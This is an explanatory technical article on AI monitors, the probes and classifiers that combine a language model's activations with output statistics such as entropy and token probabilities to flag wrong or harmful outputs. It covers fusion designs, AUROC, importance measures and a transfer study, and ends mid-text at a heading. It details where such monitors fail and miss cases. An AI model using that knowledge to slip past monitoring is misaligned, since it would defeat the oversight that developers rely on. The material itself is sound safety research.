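# Why AI monitors that read both activations and output statistics can neglect the smaller group of features

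## Monitors that read activations and output statistics

A monitor is a classifier that reads signals from an AI model and scores how likely the model's output is to be wrong or harmful. Companies use monitors to catch false answers ("hallucinations") before someone relies on them, and to cut off users who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Many monitors read only the text of the conversation. Others use data from the model's computation, which comes in two groups. Activations are thousands of numbers from inside the model, and output statistics are a few numbers computed from the model's output probabilities or from several sampled answers.

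Some monitors feed both activations and output statistics to a single classifier, which learns how much weight to give each group. There may be 800 or more activations for every output statistic. Ha and Vo (2025) built such a monitor in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, got mixed results, and concluded that the classifier sometimes gave the output statistics too little weight. Evaluating that conclusion requires knowing what the two groups are and how a classifier combines them.

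### From activations to probabilities

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token. These vectors are the activations, or hidden states. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the two models that Ha and Vo studied, each have 32 layers and use vectors of 4,096 numbers.

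After the last layer, the model projects the final vector onto its vocabulary, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Vocabularies are large: 131,072 tokens in the case of Mistral Small 3.1. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. In practice, changing the temperature usually doesn't affect statistics computed from these probabilities, because common serving software reports probabilities at T = 1 whatever temperature it used to pick the token (Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*).

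A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as its input. For an activation vector h it computes

s = w · h + b, and then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training picks w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], over examples with a known label y of 0 or 1. The language model itself stays fixed.

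Every token has its own activations, so the designer also has to choose which tokens to read. Ha and Vo read the last token of the answer, at a middle layer. Averaging over all tokens works badly on long inputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a dangerous passage may be a tiny part of a long prompt, so noise from the rest obscures it. They got better results by scoring each token, smoothing the scores with a running average and keeping the highest value.

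Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small second language model, Gemma 3 4B, over the same token takes about 8 billion.

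### The main output statistics

In an answer of N tokens, p_n is the probability that the model gave to the token it produced at position n, and p_n(w) is the probability it gave at that position to a given token w in the vocabulary.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | H_n = −Σ_w p_n(w) log p_n(w) | How widely the model spreads its probability at one position |
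| Average negative log-probability | −(1/N) Σ_n log p_n | How improbable the answer's tokens were on the whole |
| Maximum negative log-probability | max_n (−log p_n) | How improbable the single least likely token was |
| Top-choice probability | max_w p_n(w) | How strongly the model favours its first choice |
| Agreement across samples (semantic entropy) | −Σ_c (k_c/K) log(k_c/K) | How much K sampled answers differ in meaning, when k_c of them share meaning c |

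The average and maximum negative log-probability of an answer's tokens can behave differently. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.88 and the maximum is 2.30, using natural logarithms. Adding more high-probability tokens would lower the average but leave the maximum unchanged. This difference matters for wrong answers because the error may be in a single name or date.

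Semantic entropy, in the last row of the table, measures how much whole answers vary in meaning. If ten sampled answers all mean the same thing, it is 0. If seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, it is 0.80. It takes the most compute of the five statistics because the model has to answer the same question several times, while the other four can be computed from a single answer.

Designers derive many more numbers from the same data. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists, among others, the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the log-probabilities, the log-probability of the last token, and the largest jump in entropy from one token to the next. The full distribution isn't always available. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may reveal only the top few log-probabilities for each token (at most 20 in OpenAI's case, when Moslonka and colleagues wrote).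 The loss is small. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, candidates outside the ten most likely typically held less than a ten-thousandth of the total probability.

### A question with four options

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model must answer A, B, C or D, and its logits for those tokens are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Following Ha and Vo, the monitor applies the softmax to these four logits alone. Their exponentials sum to 11.475, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities.

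| Option | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | −p log p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.283 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.341 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0.213 |
| D | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | 0.110 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of about 0.95. Four equally likely options would give log 4, or 1.39, and complete certainty would give 0, so this model leans towards A without being sure. (With logarithms to base 2, the same entropy is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.)

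Ha and Vo then sort the four probabilities from highest to lowest and append the entropy, which gives five output statistics: 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 and 0.95. After sorting, the statistics no longer show which letter the model preferred, only how the probability was spread across the four letters. Only three of the five numbers can vary freely, because the probabilities must sum to one and the entropy is calculated from them.

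### Joining the groups and scoring the result

The monitor now has 4,096 activations from one layer and 5 output statistics. The most direct way to use both is early fusion, or concatenation, which joins them into a single vector of 4,101 numbers and trains one classifier on it. In late fusion, each group has its own scorer, and the monitor combines the scores.

```
EARLY FUSION
activations (4,096) + output statistics (5) → one vector (4,101) → one classifier → score

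LATE FUSION
activations (4,096)   → scorer A → score A ─┐
output statistics (5) → scorer B → score B ─┴→ combined score
```

Terminology in the literature is loose. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses a "stacked classifier" that pools two blocks of features in one input, which is early fusion under the definitions used here. Strictly speaking, stacking is a kind of late fusion in which a second model learns how to weight the scores.

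If every part is linear, the two designs can represent the same monitors, because a weighted sum of two linear scores is itself a linear function of all 4,101 inputs. They differ in how training sets the weights. Early fusion fits all 4,101 at once, so the 4,096 activations can account for differences in the labels that the five output statistics would otherwise explain. Late fusion fits scorer B to the five statistics alone. Any neglect in the linear case must therefore come from the fitting, since the joined classifier is able to use every input.

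The labels depend on the monitor's purpose. For wrong answers, the label marks whether an answer is right. This is easy to decide with multiple choice and harder with free text, where Ha and Vo measure word overlap with the reference answer and Moslonka and colleagues use a second language model as the judge. That judge agreed with human annotators on 1,275 of 1,333 answers, so a few percent of the labels are in dispute. For misuse, the label marks whether a request or response is harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

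Most results in this field are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters. If a monitor predicts correctness, as Ha and Vo's does, reversing its scores gives the same AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

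A monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should catch. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes interactions in the test data. A small gain in AUROC from adding output statistics might therefore help a lot in deployment or not at all, depending on the false positive rates at which detection improves.

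### Why a designer would want both

Probes on activations often predict errors better than probabilities or entropy alone. One reason is that a model can produce a wrong answer with near-certainty. Such an error has low entropy, so a monitor that reads only output statistics will miss it, but the activations may still differ from those behind a correct answer.

Much of what activations encode is specific to the task, so a probe trained on one task can do poorly on another. Ha and Vo trained a probe on SWAG, a set of commonsense questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on other SWAG questions. A probe trained on the exam questions of MMLU reached 0.55 on SWAG, barely above guessing. Output statistics should transfer better. An entropy near zero means that the model put nearly all its probability on one option, whether the question was about chemistry or the next line of a story. Ha and Vo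 therefore call these features "data-agnostic".

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) found that token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to the complexity of Arabic word forms. The mismatch was large enough that they rescaled the features separately for each language before moving a monitor from one to the other. A threshold on the top token's probability tuned in English would not mean the same thing in Arabic.

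The two groups of features also overlap. The model computes its probabilities from the final layer's activations, so token entropy adds no information to those activations. A linear probe still can't compute entropy exactly, because entropy involves exponentials and logarithms over the whole vocabulary, and most probes read a middle layer instead of the final one. But because of the overlap, giving the five output statistics little weight may sometimes be justified.

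### How developers use these monitors

Activation probes moved from research into products during 2025 and 2026, mainly to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes what it flags to a separate language model.

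How well a probe does alone varies from study to study. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes with two specialised text monitors on the same responses. The probes had AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text monitors had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the probe did better than the text monitor. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages on Reflection AI's Beam model, while a text monitor built on the Kimi K3 model caught 72.7%. The probe carries a memory from token to token and learned from over a million labelled passages, which is much more than the usual linear readout gets. Running on an extra processor, it cut the model's output speed by 0.6%.

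Misuse monitors that draw on more than one source usually combine finished scores or verdicts. McKenzie and colleagues average a probe's score with a language model's in uncertain cases. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic tried on live traffic in December 2025, adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times a text classifier's for conversations that the probe has flagged. This is late fusion, but the second score comes from a model that reads the text, not from output statistics such as entropy and token probabilities. Findings about the neglect of output statistics therefore apply to these systems only by extrapolation.

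Monitors for wrong answers are the ones that use both groups of features, and their designers more often join the raw features. Ha and Vo's vector of 4,101 features is one example. Alansari and colleagues also concatenate features from hidden states, attention and token probabilities and feed them to a small neural network, but they first reduce the hidden states to measures of how much the vectors change between layers. For a 32-layer model, that leaves about 30 numbers instead of thousands, so the hidden-state features outnumber the token probabilities by much less.

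## What counts as ignoring a group of features

A small weight on the output statistics is easy to observe. Calling it too small, as Ha and Vo did, means claiming that a monitor with the same features and training data could perform better by getting more useful information from the output statistics. Most published numbers about feature groups don't measure this possible improvement, and they can conflict even for the same monitor.

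### Four quantities

Let a be the activations and o the output statistics. Let A(S) be the AUROC on new data of a monitor trained on the feature set S, and let A\*(a, o) be the best AUROC that a monitor could reach with both groups and the same training data.

| Quantity | Definition for the output statistics |
| --- | --- |
| Predictive power alone | A(o), compared with 0.5 for guessing |
| Conditional gain | A(a, o) − A(a) |
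| Reliance | How much the output statistics move the trained joint monitor's scores, or how much its AUROC falls when someone scrambles them |
| Underuse | A\*(a, o) − A(a, o), as far as the cause is that the output statistics have too little influence |

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, give general definitions of everything in the table except underuse. They measure predictive power by training a model on the group alone and comparing its error with that of a model that always predicts the average. For conditional gain, they remove the group, retrain, and record the rise in error. For reliance, they leave the trained model unchanged and shuffle the group's values across examples. Researchers use "ablation" both for removing a group and retraining, which measures conditional gain, and for blanking out the group in a trained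 model, which measures reliance.

Au and colleagues also ran a simulation in which these measures gave different results. It used 1,000 examples with three groups of ten features. Groups 1 and 2 were near-copies of each other and carried a strong signal about the target. Group 3 carried a weaker signal of its own. They trained a support vector machine, a standard non-linear model, on all thirty features. The numbers below are differences in prediction error, so a larger number means a more important group.

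| Group | Power alone | Conditional gain | Reliance (shuffling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.93 | −0.01 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 0.00 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.75 |

The trained model used both copies, so shuffling either one made its predictions worse. A model retrained without one copy used the other and predicted just as well. Group 3 ranks last on power and reliance, but it is the only group whose removal makes predictions worse.

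*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern inside a language model. It split the activation at the last token into the part along the directions that most affect the token probabilities and the remainder. A probe on the remainder alone predicted correct answers with a high AUROC. But a probe on the whole activation did barely better than a probe on the first part, so the remainder had almost no conditional gain.

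### Five cases in numbers

The cases below are invented, with figures chosen to be consistent with each other. In most of them the activations alone reach an AUROC of 0.80 and the output statistics alone reach 0.70. How well the best combination does depends on how much the two groups overlap. Suppose that each group yields a normally distributed score with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that the two scores are independent once it is known whether the answer was right. Then

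A\*(a, o) = Φ(√(z_a² + z_o²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point at which Φ equals the group's own AUROC. Here z_a is 0.842 and z_o is 0.524, which gives Φ(0.992), or 0.84. If the output statistics only repeat part of what the activations show, the best combination stays at 0.80. Reliance in the table is the output statistics' share of the two groups' total influence on the score.

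| Case | Activations alone | Output statistics alone | Joint monitor | Best obtainable | Reliance on output statistics | Conditional gain | Underuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Underused | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Well used | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 38% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Interchangeable | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
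| Useful only in combination | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 35% | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The redundant and underused cases agree on every number that an ordinary experiment reports. Both monitors give the output statistics 3% of the influence, and in both the output statistics add nothing to the AUROC. The only difference is in the best obtainable result, which nobody can observe directly. It follows that a conditional gain of zero doesn't establish redundancy. The gain that was available splits into the gain that the monitor achieved and the gain that it missed:

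A\*(a, o) − A(a) = [A(a, o) − A(a)] + [A\*(a, o) − A(a, o)].

If adding output statistics to a probe brings no improvement, that result measures the first bracket as zero but doesn't show whether the second bracket is also zero.

In the interchangeable case, half of the influence on the monitor's score comes from a group that the monitor could do without. In the last case, by contrast, the output statistics predict nothing by themselves but still improve the monitor. This can happen if the activations' score drifts with something irrelevant, such as the length of the answer, and one of the output statistics tracks length, because the classifier can then subtract the drift. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses a dataset whose task requires both inputs by design, because the label records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

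### Why reliance is hard to read

Ha and Vo measured reliance with SHAP values. A SHAP value estimates how far one feature moved one prediction away from the average prediction. The calculation, based on a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players, adds the feature to each possible subset of the other features and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in the prediction. For a linear monitor with independent features, this reduces to w_j(x_j − x̄_j), the feature's weight times its distance from its own mean. Researchers usually rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value over a test set.

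Ranking individual features is a poor way to measure how much a group contributes. Suppose the five output statistics have average absolute SHAP values of 0.012, 0.010, 0.010, 0.009 and 0.009, and each of the 4,096 activations has 0.0005. The output statistics take the first five places, and the top one is 24 times as large as any activation. But the output statistics add up to 0.05 and the activations to 2.05, so the output statistics account for only 2.4% of the total.

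That 2.4% can also mislead, because SHAP values have signs, and some activations raise the score while others lower it within the same prediction. If each activation contributes either +0.0005 or −0.0005 and the signs are independent, the typical size of their sum is 0.0005 × √4,096, or about 0.03. If the five output statistics all push in the same direction, their sum is 0.05, so they affect the final score more than all the activations combined. Measuring a group's contribution therefore requires adding up its signed values within each prediction, then averaging the absolute values of those sums across predictions. Ha and Vo's published rankings list features one at a time, so they don't show how the contributions of the two groups compare.

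*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) reviews three other shortcuts, all of which combine single-feature scores into a group score. Sums favour larger groups, averages understate a group in which only a few features matter, and the maximum ignores every feature except the highest-scoring one. In the example above, the sum favours the activations by 41 to 1 and the average favours the output statistics by 20 to 1.

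Dividing a group's importance by its size, which some researchers recommend, amounts to taking the average. Au and colleagues tried it on a group of six features, two of them useful, and a group of two, one of them useful. All three useful features had the same effect on the target. The larger group was about twice as important as the smaller one before the division and less important than it afterward.

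Game theory's rule also works on whole groups. With two groups and AUROC as the payout, the output statistics receive

½[A(a, o) − A(a)] + ½[A(o) − 0.5],

which is the average of their conditional gain and their power alone. In the redundant case this comes to ½(0) + ½(0.20), or 0.10, for features that improve nothing. The rule is fair as a division of credit, but it doesn't show what would happen if a designer dropped the group.

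Shuffling has a different problem, because it gives the monitor inputs that could never occur. Shuffling each output statistic separately may put a top probability of 0.99 next to an entropy of 1.39, which is possible with four options only if they are equally likely. Shuffling the five together avoids this, but it still pairs the activations of a confident answer with the output statistics of an unsure one. The monitor was not trained on such cases, so its response to them may have little to do with its response to real data.

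Chamma and colleagues therefore shuffle only the part of a group that the other features can't predict. In one version, a random forest predicts the group from all the other features. The method then shuffles the prediction errors across examples and adds them back to the predictions. For a monitor, this would measure how much it relies on information in the output statistics that the activations don't provide. A score near zero could mean either that this extra information is useless or that the monitor fails to use it.

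Even a sound reliance score measures how much the trained model relies on a group, which can differ from how useful the group is. In another of Au and colleagues' simulations, three groups had exactly the same effect on the target but differed in how strongly the features within each group correlated with each other. In a random forest, the least correlated group scored less than half as high as the most correlated one. The forest evidently relied on some groups more than others for reasons unrelated to their usefulness.

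### Do the activations already contain the output statistics?

The standard defence of giving the output statistics a low weight is that they must be redundant, since the model computes its probabilities from its activations. This would make neglect harmless only if the statistic is a function of the model's activations, the monitor reads those particular activations, its classifier can compute the function, and training finds it from a limited number of examples.

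The first condition holds for statistics of a single next-token distribution, such as entropy and the top-choice probability, because they are functions of the last layer's activation. Liang and colleagues point out that this activation contains more information than the probabilities do, since the model normalises it before projecting it onto the vocabulary, which discards its length. Doubling every number in the activation would leave the probabilities unchanged.

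Other output statistics depend on more than one activation.

| Output statistic | What it takes to determine it |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy or top-choice probability at one position | The last layer's activation at that position |
| Log-probability of the token produced there | The same activation, and which token the model picked |
| Average or maximum over an answer of N tokens | The last layer's activations at N positions, and the N tokens |
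| Agreement across K samples | K runs of the model, and a rule for when two answers mean the same |

A maximum over forty tokens depends on forty activations, while a probe on the last token reads only one. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that activation may reflect uncertainty at an earlier token, but this isn't guaranteed.

Agreement across samples is further removed from the activations of a single run. In principle, the model's weights and the prompt determine the probability of every possible answer, and so of every meaning, but getting those probabilities requires running the model again. Liang and colleagues drew 20 samples per question for their measure of meaning. A dispersion score in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses ten continuations of 64 tokens each, or 640 extra tokens per prompt. A probe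 that reads one activation from one run can at best estimate how much such samples would agree.

Most monitors don't read the last layer. Ha and Vo's classifier reads layer 15 of 32, and later layers bring in information from other positions, so the activation it reads at one token doesn't determine the final probabilities even at that token. In their multiple-choice set-up, the position is also mismatched. The activation at each position yields the probabilities for the next token, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D come from the position just before the answer, but the monitor reads its activation at the answer itself. That activation therefore doesn't contain these features, regardless of what a classifier can compute from it.

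### What a linear probe can recover

Suppose a monitor did read the right activation. Entropy would still be awkward for a linear probe, as a case with two options shows. Let d be the logit of the first option minus the logit of the second. Entropy is highest when d is 0 and falls off equally on both sides. Take four questions where the model is right when it is sure and wrong when it isn't:

| d | Entropy | Answer |
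| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.19 | Right |
| −0.5 | 0.66 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.19 | Right |

Entropy separates the wrong answers from the right ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A linear probe on d can only rank the four questions in increasing or decreasing order of d. In either order, the wrong answer outscores the right one in two of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe therefore does no better than guessing, even though the entropy can be computed from d.

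The example is deliberately harsh, since a real activation has thousands of dimensions and the model may represent its own confidence along one of them, where a linear probe can read it. According to a standard theorem in information theory, processing data can never add information about a label. But the theorem fails under the measure proposed in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which counts only the information that a given family of predictors can use. Under that measure, computation can "create usable information". For example, an encrypted message contains the sender's plans, but an eavesdropper who can't break the code learns nothing until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same reasoning to computed features, which add no new information but can make existing information easier to use. It also notes that training may not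 find the best predictor in the family, so even a classifier that could compute entropy might not learn to.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this matters in practice. The method takes internal states from every layer of a model, applies the model's own final projection to each, and keeps only the entropy of the result. This gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, all functions of internal states. A small neural network trained on these entropies beat SAPLMA, an earlier detector that classifies raw hidden states, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3 8B on the reading-comprehension questions of SQuAD 2.0, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA. SAPLMA reads only one layer, so part of the difference may come from reading more of the model rather than from computing entropies.

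A non-linear probe could instead learn to compute something like entropy itself. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3 8B in *From Signals to Transfer* and found little benefit for features that were already strong, such as raw hidden states. The more flexible probes generally did worse on tasks they hadn't seen in training. The researchers also found that adding sequence probability or entropy to hidden states reliably raised AUROC on tasks seen in training, so in practice these statistics aren't fully redundant with hidden states. But the redundancy can be nearly complete, since performance on multiple-choice questions barely improved when Liang and colleagues added activations to output statistics.

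Redundancy therefore has to be measured for each monitor. The argument that output statistics are redundant by construction is strongest for a single token's entropy when the monitor reads the last layer at the right position, and weakest for agreement between samples.

### How sound and video differ

Much of the research on neglected inputs concerns models that combine sound with video, or text with images. A camera and a microphone record the same event separately, and neither recording is computed from the other. Any overlap between the recordings therefore depends on the data, and knowing how they were made isn't enough to show that one is redundant.

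Neglect can also be harmless when the ignored input holds almost no information about the label, whether or not the other input repeats it. Hu and colleagues trained networks to judge the sentiment of Twitter posts from their text and attached images. A network given only the text did as well as the ones given both. The images alone gave results only slightly better than guessing, and many of them seemed unrelated to the sentiment label.

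One of their datasets, CMU-MOSEI, is closer to a monitor's situation. It contains videos of people speaking, with text transcribed from the audio. Like an output statistic, the transcript is derived from another input. Yet models trained on the text alone are almost as accurate as the best models that use several inputs. Dropping the transcripts because the audio already contains the words would discard the most useful input in the dataset.

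### Tests that would show underuse

A\*(a, o), the best obtainable AUROC, can't be observed, so a test for underuse has to look for another monitor with the same features and training data but a higher AUROC. A\*(a, o) is at least as high as that monitor's AUROC, so the gap between the two monitors is a lower bound on the shortfall. The gap alone doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from giving the output statistics too little influence, and some comparison monitors test this better than others.

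The simplest comparison is with a monitor trained on the output statistics alone. A linear joint monitor could match it by setting all 4,096 activation weights to zero, so if the joint monitor does worse, its training has gone wrong. The cause may be a poor fit to the activations. For example, if the output statistics yield a score that separates right from wrong answers by one standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.76. If a badly fitted activation score adds independent noise with the same standard deviation, the AUROC drops to 0.69. Shrinking the activations' contribution would help, but fitting them properly might help much more. The comparison also misses milder cases. In the underused case above, the joint monitor passes easily, scoring 0.80 against 0.70 for the output statistics alone, even though it is still 0.04 below what it could reach.

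Stacking is a more demanding comparison, provided that it learns how to weight the two scores from examples that weren't used to train the scorers. If a stacked monitor beats the joint one on the same data, the joint monitor has left some information unused. But stacking may also tune the penalty on the activations separately or use a more flexible scorer for the output statistics, and either could account for the gain. A useful control is to shuffle the output statistics in both the training and the test data and repeat the comparison. If stacking still wins by just as much, the output statistics weren't the reason for the gain. A tie doesn't rule out neglect by the joint monitor, because stacking combines finished scores and can't use interactions between a particular activation and a particular statistic, so both monitors may fall short of the best result.

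The most specific evidence comes from changing only the small group's scale or penalty. Many training methods penalise large weights, and a feature measured on a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Multiplying the output statistics by ten therefore reduces the penalty for using them without changing the information they contain. If AUROC on new data then rises and nothing else has changed, the earlier setting gave them too little influence. A linear monitor can be tested in a similar way without retraining. Its score is the sum of s_a, from the activations, and s_o, from the output statistics, so one can compute s_a + c·s_o for several values of c. If the best c is well above 1, the fitted monitor underweighted the output statistics relative to the activations.

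If rescaling the output statistics doesn't change a monitor's performance, the monitor may still be neglecting them. Decision trees split on the order of a feature's values, which multiplication by ten doesn't change, so a forest could neglect the output statistics badly and perform the same after rescaling. Even for a linear monitor, rescaling the group as a whole can't correct a poor balance of weights within it. Someone who does see an improvement may also be misled, because trying ten scales and reporting the best test-set result will often produce a spurious gain. The scale therefore has to be chosen on separate validation data.

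Chance affects all of these comparisons. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.80, a measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. Two monitors tested on the same answers tend to make the same errors, so the difference between their AUROCs has a smaller standard error. Still, a gap of 0.005 needs a paired test before it counts as evidence of a real difference.

Distribution shift complicates the verdict further, because the weights that suit a monitor's training task may not suit the task it is used on. In the well-used case, the output statistics have 38% of the influence and the AUROC is 0.84. Suppose that on a new task the AUROC of the activations alone falls to 0.55, about what Ha and Vo's probe scored when it was moved from MMLU to SWAG, while that of the output statistics stays at 0.70. Under the same assumptions as before, the joint monitor scores 0.65,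 which is worse than the output statistics alone. The ideal share for the output statistics on the new task would be about 80%.

Every test above could show underuse on the new task even if training made the best possible use of its data. Each test is therefore worth running on both the new task and held-out examples from the training task. Underuse on both suggests a fault in the fitting, which a better training method might fix. If underuse appears only on the new task, the training data did not justify weighting the output statistics more heavily. The justification has to come from elsewhere, such as labelled examples from other tasks or a prior judgement that output statistics transfer better.

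## A direct test with four or five output statistics

Ha and Vo wanted monitors that detect wrong answers to work on tasks absent from their training data. They trained monitors on activations, with and without four or five output statistics, and tested both versions on other datasets. They also varied the number of activations from 300 to 20,480, so their results are direct evidence about whether a large group of features causes a monitor to neglect a small one.

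### Models, datasets and monitors

The language models were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The six datasets cover three kinds of task, each in two formats.

| Task | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | SQuAD |
| Commonsense reasoning | SWAG | Winogrande |

For multiple-choice questions, the output statistics were the four sorted option probabilities and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the average and maximum token entropy.

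The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Ha and Vo adapted it from a monitor that Liu, Pan and colleagues built from the same two groups of features in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024). Their version received three nested sets of activations from the last token of the answer, each with and without the output statistics. The smallest set holds the 300 activations from layer 15 that correlate most strongly with the labels, the middle set holds all 4,096 from that layer, and the largest holds all 20,480 from layers 13 to 17.

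The paper's notation puts the test data first, so "SWAG-RACE" is a monitor trained on RACE and tested on SWAG. The published accuracies fit that order. Nearly all are multiples of 0.0005, as they would be with 2,000 test answers, except in tests with SQuAD named first. Below, an arrow runs from the training data to the test data, so the same test is written RACE → SWAG.

There are nine tests for each model and format, or 36 in all. Six of the nine train on one dataset and test on another, and the other three train on two datasets and test on the third.

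### Accuracy and AUROC on new datasets

Monitors that read only activations transferred badly between datasets. They had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.52 to 0.79 on other datasets.

Adding the output statistics to the 4,096 activations raised accuracy in 33 of the 36 transfer tests, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. Accuracy is the share of answers the monitor correctly classified as right or wrong, using a score cut-off of 0.5. Adding the statistics raised AUROC in 32 tests and lowered it in four.

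| Model and format | Accuracy rose | Average change in accuracy | AUROC rose | Average change in AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, multiple choice | 7 of 9 | +0.9 points | 5 of 9 | +0.006 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 8 of 9 | +1.5 points | 9 of 9 | +0.025 |
| Llama 2, short answer | 9 of 9 | +5.6 points | 9 of 9 | +0.058 |
| Mistral, short answer | 9 of 9 | +4.2 points | 9 of 9 | +0.040 |

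The largest gains in accuracy and AUROC were both with Llama 2. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.9% on TriviaQA → SQuAD, and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 on SQuAD and Winogrande → TriviaQA. Short answers may have gained more because their output statistics cover every token of the answer, while the activations come only from the last token.

AUROC is a better guide here than accuracy, which depends on a cut-off of 0.5 that can suit one dataset and not another. With Mistral and activations alone, RACE → MMLU and MMLU → RACE had almost the same AUROC (0.735 and 0.731), but their accuracies were 67% and 59%. Some of the gains in accuracy may therefore come from scores shifting relative to the cut-off. Adding the output statistics also raised expected calibration error, the average gap between a monitor's confidence and how often it is right, in 30 of the 36 tests. Ha and Vo consider these differences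 negligible, but on SQuAD → TriviaQA with Llama 2 the error nearly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.15.

Every test in which accuracy or AUROC failed to rise involves SWAG.

| Model | Training → test | Accuracy without → with | AUROC without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | RACE → SWAG | 53.0% → 50.8% | 0.534 → 0.514 |
| Llama 2 | SWAG → MMLU | 51.7% → 51.7% | 0.547 → 0.522 |
| Llama 2 | MMLU → SWAG | 52.6% → 52.7% | 0.547 → 0.542 |
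| Llama 2 | MMLU and RACE → SWAG | 52.7% → 53.2% | 0.548 → 0.542 |
| Mistral | MMLU and RACE → SWAG | 58.8% → 57.7% | 0.682 → 0.695 |

Some of these changes, and some of the gains, could be due to chance. For Llama 2 on multiple choice, Ha and Vo published how many verdicts changed in each direction, which allows a paired test. On RACE → MMLU, 251 verdicts became correct and 199 became wrong. The difference divided by the square root of the total is 52/√450, or 2.45, and this figure would fall outside ±1.96 by chance only one time in twenty. Three of the seven gains pass that test, but the drop on RACE → SWAG, at −1.59, does not.

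Mistral's drop is 21 answers out of 2,000. It would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 115 verdicts had changed in either direction, and in the nine published cases between 284 and 916 changed. So neither of the two drops is firm evidence that output statistics can reduce accuracy. The changes on short answers were all gains, averaging four or five points, and are much harder to attribute to chance.

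### Why neglect costs more under distribution shift

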